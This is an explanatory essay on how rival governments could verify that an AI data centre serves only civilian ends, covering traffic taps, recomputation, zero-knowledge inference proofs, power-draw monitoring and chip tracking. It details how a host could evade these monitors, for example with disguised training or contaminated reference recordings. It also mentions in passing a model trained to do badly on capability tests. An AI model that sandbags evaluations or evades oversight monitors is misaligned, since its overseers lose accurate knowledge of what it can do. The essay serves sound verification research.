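Suppose a hospital doctor asks the chatbot to summarise a discharge letter. The request travels along an optical fibre to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips that can handle it without help from the rest of the site. On the way, it passes through a passive splitter, an optical part with no electronics that sends a copy of the light down a second fibre. That fibre leads to a network tap, supplied by the verifier, that hashes the data and sends the verifier only the hashes. The tap has fixed circuits and no software to hack, and it does not pick out or interpret the doctor's request. The reply leaves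 the pod through the same arrangement.

The host now has a foreign device on its premises and has to make sure that the device sends out only hashes. Another splitter gives the host a copy of the tap's output, which the host compares with hashes it has calculated itself. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses, so the host's own gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and forwards it in batches or at random times. Because the gateway could change the hashes, a further splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's device.

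The host stores the traffic and a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job. Weeks later, the verifier draws some hashes at random, including the one for the doctor's request. This challenge goes through a one-way link into an auditing environment, an isolated set of machines inside the host's facility that might fill only three racks. The host loads the stored traffic for those hashes. The machines hash it again and compare the result with the tap's record, so the host cannot substitute a different request at this stage. They then reassemble the request and the reply, run the declared model on the request, and compare the new reply with the recorded one.

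Any machine fast enough to run a large model is too complicated to trust fully. Cankaya therefore gives each side its own very simple processor, which directs a fast, untrusted machine. The fast machine receives the model and the request, but not the reply that the host claims the model gave, so it cannot copy the expected answer. The simple processor then compares the two replies. Each side does this separately, and their results have to agree. Only a short message in a format the governments agreed beforehand, such as "pass" or the hashes of the records that failed, leaves the building, so the discharge letter stays inside.

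The two sides need to inspect only the splitters and one-way links together, and these contain no logic that could secretly work for someone else. Either side can have one swapped out at short notice and sent to a laboratory. Similar recording equipment is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy, time-stamp and store traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya wants the additions to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

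### What the taps still take for granted

The architecture only works if nothing can enter or leave the pod except through the tapped fibres. The host might try to get data out by radio or through the power supply, so the pod needs filters and jamming equipment. It also needs cameras, sensors or guards to stop anyone from secretly rewiring it. The host can build a replica of the pod and its safeguards and practise attacks in secret, but an attack that works on the replica must still get past every layer of the real system each time.

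The two sides also have to know where the chips are, because a tap on one pod gives no information about a hall the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya considers chip tracking essential but leaves it out of the design, partly because the solutions look more political than technical. The design also assumes the two sides have already installed everything correctly.

A check could fail because of a software bug, a memory error from a cosmic ray, or an attempt to cheat, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If the rival treats every failure as fraud, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but if it dismisses failures, the host can pass off cheating as a fault. Cankaya wants the two governments to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate anything unusual, though the paper doesn't detail how such an investigation would work.

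Training is harder to monitor this way than chatbot traffic. During a large training run, the pods constantly exchange updates to the model, so the taps would have to either surround the whole cluster or handle its fastest internal links. Cankaya suggests that randomly sampling the light on those links may be the only practical option.

### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation works best if it gives exactly the same result as the original, but ordinary AI software does not guarantee that. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the standard double-precision format, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, which part finishes first, and how many requests the chip is processing together. A tiny difference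 can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and the rest of the reply may then change too. Chatbot output is also partly random, so the host has to record the random seed.

The verifier could accept approximate matches, but this would let the host hide some data in the output. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay for verification specialists, estimates that current prototypes cannot distinguish about 1 per cent of output from normal variation. A customer only checking whether a provider is honest could accept that, but a hostile government might fear that the 1 per cent carries the results of a secret job.

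Cankaya proposes that the host avoid arithmetic whose order depends on timing, and log everything else that affects the rounding. During inference, the only such quantity that keeps changing is the number of requests in a batch, a single integer. With this log, even a different type of machine can add the numbers in the original order. The performance loss from reproducible arithmetic seems modest. DeepSeek describes it as minimal, and the AI company Thinking Machines puts it at 5 per cent, though other companies' systems may lose more.

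There has also been progress on training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got different types of GPU to produce identical weights. The trainer calculates with more precision than it needs, rounds the results and logs the borderline cases so that the verifier rounds them the same way. They tested this on models that are very small by today's standards.

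*TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes compact fingerprints of the numbers inside a model as it runs. These stay similar across different hardware but differ noticeably if the provider has modified the model, so the check doesn't require exact reproduction. The method seems well suited to commercial disputes, but it is less reassuring against a state, which has the resources to search for modifications small enough to stay within the check's tolerance.

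### Proofs that need no rerun

With zero-knowledge proofs, the host would not have to load its files into an auditing environment. A zero-knowledge proof is data that shows that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the computation's private inputs. Roughly, the host translates the model's arithmetic into an enormous set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The encoding spreads any error so widely that the verifier can detect it with near certainty by testing the equations at a few random points. The host commits to the model's weights once, and each proof then shows that the committed model turned a particular prompt into a particular reply.

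Such proofs used to take far too much computation to be practical for large models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that could prove a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Later that year, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs that cover every token of a response.

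The computation needed for such proofs then fell sharply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve proves that a specific model produced a specific reply. Anthropic mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use, alongside consumer products and internal security.

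The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. One H100 chip can prove around 110 tokens per second. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is just under 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment lasts for roughly 16 million requests.

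With that much overhead, most businesses could not prove every request, but the rival needs proofs for only a sample. At 110 tokens per second, a single H100 at the example site, which has 10,000 chips, could prove 300 requests of this length in about 47 minutes. The proofs would total less than 6 gigabytes. If they all passed, the rival could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of that day's requests were false.

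Cankaya had already made this argument with a much slower system, which needed 803 GPU-seconds for one proof about a model with 13 billion parameters. Even at that speed, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If none of the proofs failed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.03 per cent of the requests were false. So for sampled checks of inference, the familiar objection that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation no longer looks convincing, at least for models of Maverick's size and for short requests. Software agents often work with much longer texts, and the published figures do not show how much computation proofs for those would take.

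The host and the rival also have to trust the proof software. Some earlier proof systems had gaps that let a prover prove false statements. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that its protocol has no such gaps. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. The program that creates the proofs is not formally verified. The main risk to the rival is an error in the checking program that lets a false proof pass, while the host risks an error in its own proof-creating program that reveals what the proof should hide.

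A proof about one request also doesn't show that the host disclosed the others, so the taps or some other record of what went in and out would still be necessary. Training remains a gap too, since earlier published systems handled inference or small adjustments to an existing model, not training a large one from scratch.

Commercial demand may help advance the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out proving which model version is running as commercially useful and feasible with current methods. An auditor could use such proofs to confirm, for example, that customers are getting the same model that outside experts tested. Developers could use them to detect tampering by their own staff.

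### Allowing only approved models

Since inference is much easier to check than training, a treaty could ban training at monitored sites. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses the term "inference-only verification" for mechanisms meant to show that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. The rival would then compare the model's hash with an approved list instead of working out whether an unfamiliar program is disguised training.

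The idea comes from plans to slow AI development, not from work on civilian use. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Its verification supplement (July 2026) recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Part of the appeal is economic. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments paused training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With working verification tools, the data centres could go back to serving customers.

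Inference requires far less communication between machines than conventional training does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a typical rack of AI servers needs about 20 kilobytes of incoming text per second for inference, while the fast cables between racks carry around 400 gigabytes per second, 20 million times as much. AI 2040 proposes removing those fast connections, wiping the machines' memory periodically, and recomputing a sample of the outputs. Ordinary customers would hardly notice, but conventional training would become extremely slow.

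Another option, proposed by Reuter and colleagues (2026), is for the host to divide its traffic into small jobs, each with a cap on its input, its output and the computation that links them. Training on a trillion tokens would be about a million times larger than caps suitable for ordinary replies would allow. The verifier could enforce the caps without reading the host's code, so the host could keep it secret.

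Lui sees some value in inference-only verification but warns against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to it. The alternative is to verify training directly, for instance by checking that a run stays below an agreed number of operations. Lui concedes that this is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a technical reason for similar caution. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts is inference, so a site that appears only to serve customers could do much of the training work, while a smaller hidden site does the rest. The essay assumes that a cheating developer might hide about 5 per cent of its chips, and concludes that current prototypes would hardly slow such a developer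 down.

According to the essay, verifiers could close the gap with today's algorithms in any one of three ways: accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs so exactly that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could hide anything. In a later note, its author became more optimistic that some of these tools could be ready at short notice. Much depends on how many chips the host can hide. AI 2040's most optimistic estimate is that governments could limit unmonitored computing power to about 0.1 per cent of the world's total, which would leave a cheating developer much less to work with than the essay assumes.

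A ban on training would support a civilian-use certificate by preventing the host from training a targeting model at the site. But it would also prevent the bank from training its fraud-detection model there, and the weather service could use a newly trained forecasting model only if it was trained elsewhere and both governments approved it. The approved list is a more basic problem, because the chatbot companies want it to include general-purpose models, which can summarise an intercepted radio message as easily as a hospital discharge letter. If the governments exclude these models, the site loses much of its civilian value.

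Even if the verifier could check every request exactly, it would establish only that the declared computation took place. A letter from a military hospital asking how soon a pilot could fly again would produce the same result as a civilian request, so better recomputation would not show whether the computing power served civilian ends.

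## Measuring computation and ruling out undeclared use

A rerun or a proof can test only the jobs that the host has logged. If the host trains a targeting model and leaves it out of the log, the rival has nothing to check. The rival also needs to know whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site's chips could have done, and whether the host has other chips that it never declared.

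### Balancing the books

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much work the chips did from their number, speed, utilisation and running time, subtracts the declared workloads, and checks whether the remainder exceeds the error in the estimate. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example site performs about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. If the declared jobs add up to $2.9 \times 10^{25}$, the remaining $2 \times 10^{24}$ could be a hidden training run. But the remainder would be roughly zero if the true utilisation was 37 per cent, and $5 \times 10^{24}$ if it was 44 per cent.

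Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this uncertainty. The simplest is to assume that the host runs its jobs efficiently. The verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared jobs would need at a high utilisation and compares that with the hours the chips were active. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent and an honest host manages only 40, a fifth of the site's 21.6 million chip-hours look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the host has secretly reached 50, the host can use the equivalent of 2,000 chips for undeclared work without creating a discrepancy. They suggest that the verifier could help honest hosts reach the assumed efficiency, though this would mean giving technology to a rival.

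The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But chips often repeat calculations during training, because repeating one can be quicker than fetching a stored result. A host could pass off hidden work as repetition, so the rules would have to limit how much repetition a host can claim. Another option is to compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern the verifier expects from each declared job.

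The weather service at the example site may run simulations that are not AI, and the usual checks may not work on them. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such simulations to ordinary processors, replacing them with a neural network that does the same task, or letting the verifier read the code if it is not sensitive. They would also ask whether the declared activity makes sense for the organisation. For example, a leading AI company that claimed to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

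### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the supply cable has an obvious attraction, since every operation uses energy and the reading does not depend on the host's chips or software. But the energy per operation varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power draw as

$$P = rF + P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ the energy per operation, and $P_0$ the power that the chip uses for everything else. The meter shows only $P$. A low $r$ with many operations and a high $r$ with few can therefore give the same reading.

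On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, measured values of $r$ ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, because numbers with fewer bits take less energy to multiply. The values of the numbers also changed $r$, by a factor of almost two.

They then calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity. Two limits apply. The hidden work must fit into the energy that the verifier cannot clearly assign to declared work, and it must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If declared work takes up a share $h$ of capacity, their measurements give approximately

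$$\beta(h) = \min\,[\,2.14h + 0.26,\; 2(1-h)\,]$$

More declared work gives a cheater more cover for hidden work but leaves less time to run it. The two limits meet at $h = 0.42$, where $\beta$ is 1.16. $\beta$ can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a shorter number format, which the chip processes twice as fast. This value is an upper bound that a cheater may not be able to reach. In a test with matched energy use, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

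The bound falls if the rival has other information. The table applies the results to the example site's full capacity of $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. This is only an illustration, because the measurements come from single chips and nobody has yet worked out the bound for a whole facility.

| What the rival knows besides the power reading | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Equivalent at the example site |
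|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | $9.0 \times 10^{25}$ operations |
| Also, how much energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Also, that hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads they measured | 0.071 | $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Also, that the chip was never in its cold idle state | 0.059 | $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ |

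Even the last row leaves room for more than four times the $10^{24}$ operations that MIRI proposes as a strict treaty threshold. The second row is difficult to achieve because no verifier can currently confirm the clock speed of somebody else's chips. Without that confirmation, the bound stays near 1 even if the verifier reruns the declared work. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, but this is untested.

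### Telling training from inference

Measurements can also help identify the kind of work a chip is doing. To answer a request, a chip first processes the prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the reply token by token, which mostly means fetching weights from memory. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an update that applies the changes. The update is mainly memory traffic, so the power draw dips briefly. When many chips train together, they also pause regularly to exchange results, which shows up in both network traffic and power draw.

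In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for these differences in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including memory use, power draw and data traffic to the main processor. Their software collected the readings once a second without slowing the chip. But the host controls the software that reports the readings, so it could replay old readings from an innocent job.

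Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

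That result applies to operators who are not trying to hide anything. A classifier learns whatever feature separates its examples, and a dishonest operator may be able to change that feature and still train a model. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore recorded four kinds of disguised training. The classifier that had seen only honest examples still caught nearly all runs with some disguises, but only 30 to 74 per cent of those with the hardest one. Training it on the other three disguises raised that rate to between 48 and 88 per cent, and adding a rule that looked for the dip during the weight update raised it to at least 98 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari averaged about 98 per cent accuracy across twenty families of disguise, but detected only 43 per cent of the hardest.

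Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. But they chose the disguises themselves, and a state could keep looking for better ones.

Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads by their power draw would be difficult if the adversary is a state, though easier if inspectors can temporarily access the code and record correctly labelled examples. They see more promise in restricting the connections between chips, as some inference-only schemes would. One such scheme would give each group of 128 chips fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth for text.

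Under a civilian-use certificate, the bank in the example is allowed to train its fraud-detection model, so finding training at the site would not show that the host had broken any promise.

### Comparing a chip with its own record

The rival could instead check whether the chip's activity looks like the declared work. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November. The verifier records the current a chip draws during permitted work, then watches for departures from this reference. It therefore needs no examples of forbidden work to build the detector.

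Kimpson used a clamped probe to record 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. The recordings covered idle time, inference, ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI work. All the AI jobs used a small language model with 168 million parameters. Software divided the signal into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, such as how the current's fluctuations were spread across frequencies.

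The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits data at random values. Unusual windows are separated from the rest after only a few splits, which gives them a high score. Kimpson fitted the detector only to idle time and inference, then set the alarm threshold at the score that 95 per cent of windows in a separate recording of permitted work stayed below.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows with prohibited training, including those disguised in any of the five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings, raising an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. That day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours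 of declared work.

The result is impressive for a method that never learned what training looks like. But the false-alarm rate is less certain than it seems, because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time, and the alarm occurred then. The monitor raised no alarm during declared inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, so the data are compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour on a busy chip. All 188 episodes used the same general kind of disguise, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector.

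An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the reference, so inspectors would still have to find out what had happened. The monitor's alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and the monitor flagged a training run that discarded every weight update as reliably as one that kept them.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on a reference recording made on the host's own chips. If the inspectors leave a permitted workload out of the recording, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 per cent of the declared idle time, and it flagged all prompt reading when he left that out.

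Other mistakes produce no warning. Suppose the host secretly trains a model while the rival records supposedly permitted work. If this contaminates the recording that sets the threshold, the threshold rises until hidden training falls below it. The detector missed one of the hidden runs entirely once training made up only about 5 per cent of that recording. If the contamination is in the recording used to fit the detector, the detector treats training as normal. Either way, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms on permitted work, so the rival might wrongly conclude that the host is complying.

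This can happen without cheating. In another test, Kimpson included idle time when setting the threshold but not when fitting the detector. The unfamiliar idle windows pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, again with no alarms on permitted work.

The rival can test the monitor by running known training and checking that it triggers an alarm. This would have exposed the mistake with idle time, because that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. But it would not have exposed the contaminated threshold, which still caught ordinary training more than 99 per cent of the time while missing the hidden run. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with work that resembles the permitted jobs as closely as hidden work would. Inspectors should also witness the reference recording and spread it over several days, since a monitor using a short reference from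 a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

The experiment permitted only three activities: idling, reading prompts and writing replies with one small model. The example site has banks, hospitals, a weather service and chatbot companies, which may all update their software every few weeks. The rival would need a witnessed recording of each new workload, and nobody has tested how quickly that burden grows.

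### From one chip to 10,000

One alarm every 8.8 hours is manageable for one chip, but no inspectorate could investigate every alarm if the rival monitored all 10,000 chips separately. If each chip had the same alarm rate, the site would raise about 1,100 alarms an hour, or roughly 2.5 million in 90 days. At the upper limit for busy chips, it would raise 63,000 an hour.

The rival would have to pool results across chips. It could divide the chips into groups of 100 and investigate only when at least three chips in a group raise an alarm within the same ten seconds. If each chip raises a false alarm once every 8.8 hours on average, independently of the others, the whole site would have a false group alarm about every five and a half hours. A large job would still trigger the rule, because it would run on many neighbouring chips. A job on one or two chips per group would usually escape it,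 so the rival would also have to look for single chips that stay in alarm for a long time.

It is generous to assume that false alarms on different chips are independent, because a heatwave or a software update affects thousands of chips at once, and their false alarms would then occur together. Kimpson did not test pooling, or one probe shared by several chips.

The number of sensors needed is also a problem. According to Baker and colleagues, precise measurements may require one for every chip, and installing them could mean modifying the servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply. Using fewer sensors would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

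A single power meter could monitor a whole facility for AI training. Chips training together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which creates a ripple in the site's power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this ripple, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track its frequency as it drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

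They also simulated eight kinds of disguise. The most effective hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 per cent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

These figures are encouraging for such a simple instrument, but they come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. An operator might install energy storage to help the power grid, and this could smooth out the ripple. The rival would then need another meter between the storage and the chips. Regular batches of inference might produce a similar ripple. At the example site, the meter could not easily distinguish the bank's permitted training from anything hidden.

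### Chips that nobody declared

Even if every reading from the 10,000 chips matches the host's declarations, the army could still train its targeting model in another hall or another province. The certificate might even make this easier, because the host could move its banks' and hospitals' computing work to the monitored site and free up chips elsewhere for military work, while everything it tells the rival about the site remains true.

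To rule this out, the rival has to look for chips as well as suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips because a covert data centre may be hard to find and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, while chips come from a small number of factories. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of these factories, the relevant chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors could then compare production records with declared inventories and records of destroyed chips.

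An error of 1 per cent in such a registry would leave 40,000 chips unaccounted for from a year's production of 4 million data-centre chips, enough for four sites like the example. Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to account for, because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they went. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until their destruction, possibly with an exemption for people who own only a few.

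Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing technology, but they need permission to enter. They should also check that the chips work, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. They could borrow another practice from nuclear safeguards and compare a building with its plans during construction, so that nobody can add a concealed hall later.

### Locating a chip from a distance

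Remote location checks would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A chip that delays its reply can only seem farther away than it is, because signals cannot travel faster than light. However, if somebody extracts the private key, another machine can reply from the permitted location.

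Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require non-US cloud companies that rent out its chips to use its location-verification tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets customers confirm their chips' identity and location for audits by BIS, the American export-control agency. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or which chips it would cover.

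This kind of timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate that Voltgrid News relays from Tech Times, which attributes it to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to distinguish a civilian data centre from a military one across town. Tech Times added that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake an approved location.

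Even a perfect location check does not reveal who is using a chip, since military customers can rent it remotely.

### Satellites, electricity and people

Other evidence can point to an unregistered site. Satellite images may show construction work or cooling equipment, and infrared images can reveal waste heat. Suppliers of data-centre equipment may have useful sales records. Inspectors can also look for high electricity use. If each chip uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the server, 10,000 chips need around 10 megawatts before cooling. Many factories use that much, so high consumption is only a clue to where inspectors might look.

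A determined state could hide a site from satellites by building underground or putting the chips inside an ordinary industrial plant, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as supplementary evidence. But hiding a site takes builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between a project's employees and the verifier, in a building secured by the verifier. The host would have to send all relevant employees, so that attending would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. The verifier could show them parts of the host's declarations and ask whether anything looks wrong. Rewards and offers of asylum could encourage them to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded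 whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

Interviews can also expose employees who do not intend to reveal anything, because a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. The two governments would need to agree on the questions in advance, or the host could reasonably suspect the interviewers of collecting trade secrets.

People who worked on a job may know what it was for, which none of the instruments can measure. An engineer who prepared images of tanks, for example, can recognise a military project. But such evidence is least dependable for military projects, because their staff have usually passed security checks and may face prison for talking, and adapting an existing model may take only a small team. As AI takes over more of the engineering, even large projects may employ fewer people who could come forward.

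National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host's cooperation by recruiting sources, intercepting communications and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But a national agency may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source, so other governments have to decide whether to believe its claims. Its failure to find a violation also does not prove that there was none.

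### Same readings, different models

If all of this worked well, the rival would know roughly how much computing the host did, what kind of work it was, and where the chips were, but it could still confuse a civilian model with a military one. Suppose one company trains a network to find lorries in satellite images for a traffic survey, and another trains a network of the same design and size to find missile launchers. In both cases the chips perform the same sequence of operations, move the same amount of data through memory and exchange updates of the same size. Different images produce different numbers inside the chips, which can change the power draw slightly, but the rival could not tell from a meter reading which object the network was being trained to find.

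More sensitive instruments might reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. A sensor that sensitive at the example site would give the rival the companies' models and the hospitals' letters, which the host refused to hand over. The host would therefore have good reason to insist on sensors too crude to distinguish the two networks.

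## What makes a use of AI military

A power meter cannot distinguish a network that finds lorries from one that finds missile launchers, but the two governments would agree on which is military. Other jobs are hard to classify even for someone who knows everything about them. The host and the rival need to define military use before anyone can certify that the example site served only civilian ends. There are at least five candidates. A use could be military because of who the user is, where the chips are, what data they process, what the model can do, or what people do with the output.

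Five cases help to compare definitions of military use. An image model finds crops or army vehicles in satellite pictures. A coding model finds software flaws that its user can repair or exploit. A logistics planner chooses routes for lorries carrying food or shells. A company trains a general model for the public and later adapts it for a ministry of defence. A drone's software steers it to an address, where it drops a parcel or a bomb.

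### Five definitions

If military use means use by an armed force, the verifier mainly has to identify the customer. This definition covers too much, because it includes army engineers who map flooded crops, an army payroll office that repairs its own software, and a military hospital that sends food by lorry or blood by drone. It also leaves out a private contractor that finds tanks in satellite pictures and sells the coordinates, and a civilian haulier that plans the delivery of shells. An intelligence agency that exploits a software flaw is left out too, unless the governments agree that such agencies count as armed forces. For the general model, the company's original training run, which takes most of the computing, is civilian, and only the work for the ministry is military.

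The governments could instead call a use military if it runs at a military site. Aarne and Petrie think that states may often trust their intelligence agencies to find each other's military facilities, in which case nobody would need to verify civilian chips. They add that some dangerous military applications may not depend on any site that is easy to detect. The military version of all five cases could run at the example site, with officers logging in remotely, and the drone may carry its own chip. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what nuclear arms control can teach AI verification, notes that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The definition is also too broad, since a computer on an army base may only forecast the weather or plan canteen deliveries.

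Nuclear inspectors have learned how easily a state can evade inspections limited to a list of sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the declared facilities that inspectors were visiting.

A definition by data would count a use as military if it involves weapons or targeting data. Baker and colleagues suggest this approach for a rule against large models that specialise in military work, though they warn that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow applications. The definition suits the image model best, because a crop survey doesn't need thousands of labelled images of missile launchers. Even here, it can be too broad. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, point out that machine learning may help analysts notice changes at sensitive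 facilities in satellite images. A model that helps arms inspectors may therefore train on the same pictures as one that helps bomber crews.

In the other cases, the data reveals little about whether the use is military. The coding model receives the same program whether its user wants to repair it or break into it. The logistics planner needs weights and addresses, and a pallet of shells can appear in its records as 900 kilograms of freight. The drone needs a map, the wind speed and the weight of its load. A general model is trained on text that includes military history and old field manuals, so a strict rule about data would classify nearly every chatbot as military. A lenient rule would let the ministry adapt the model with ordinary office documents and then use it to plan operations.

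Under a definition by capability, a use is military if the model can do militarily decisive work, whoever runs it. Only this definition would cover the general model before the ministry adapts it. It would also cover most of the example site's chatbots, and the coding model while a hospital uses it to repair its own systems. Yet it could miss the image model, the logistics planner and the drone's software, which may be technically unremarkable yet matter a great deal to an army. The definition would also be hard to apply. Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the worrying capabilities in advance, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests for them.

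A definition by effect depends on what people do with the output, which is what the rival cares about. It classifies all five cases as most people would, because it separates the bomb from the parcel and the break-in from the repair. However, nobody can apply it reliably when the job runs. Suppose the image model maps crops in March, the rival accepts a certificate in April, and in June a general uses the map to find fields dry enough for tanks. The certificate has become false although nothing at the site has changed. There is also no obvious point at which to stop counting effects. The bank pays soldiers' wages and the weather service's forecasts help pilots, so the governments would have to decide how direct a military effect must be to count.

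Shaw and colleagues write that the threats from AI depend far less on the model than on its user, the information it can access and the decisions it may shape. That is a reason to define military use by user, data and effect rather than by capability. A treaty would probably combine several definitions, for example by covering any job that an armed force orders or that uses targeting data, but exempting military hospitals. The user and the facility are the easiest criteria to check, but also the easiest to evade, because the host can give the work to a contractor or move it to a civilian site.

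### The sceptical argument

The trouble with the definition by effect leads to a general argument against certifying purpose with hardware:

1. Attestation provides evidence about a computation, such as which machine ran which program on which data.
2. The same computation can serve a civilian or a military end.
3. Which end it serves depends on people and events outside the computation.
4. Therefore, attestation alone cannot certify the purpose.

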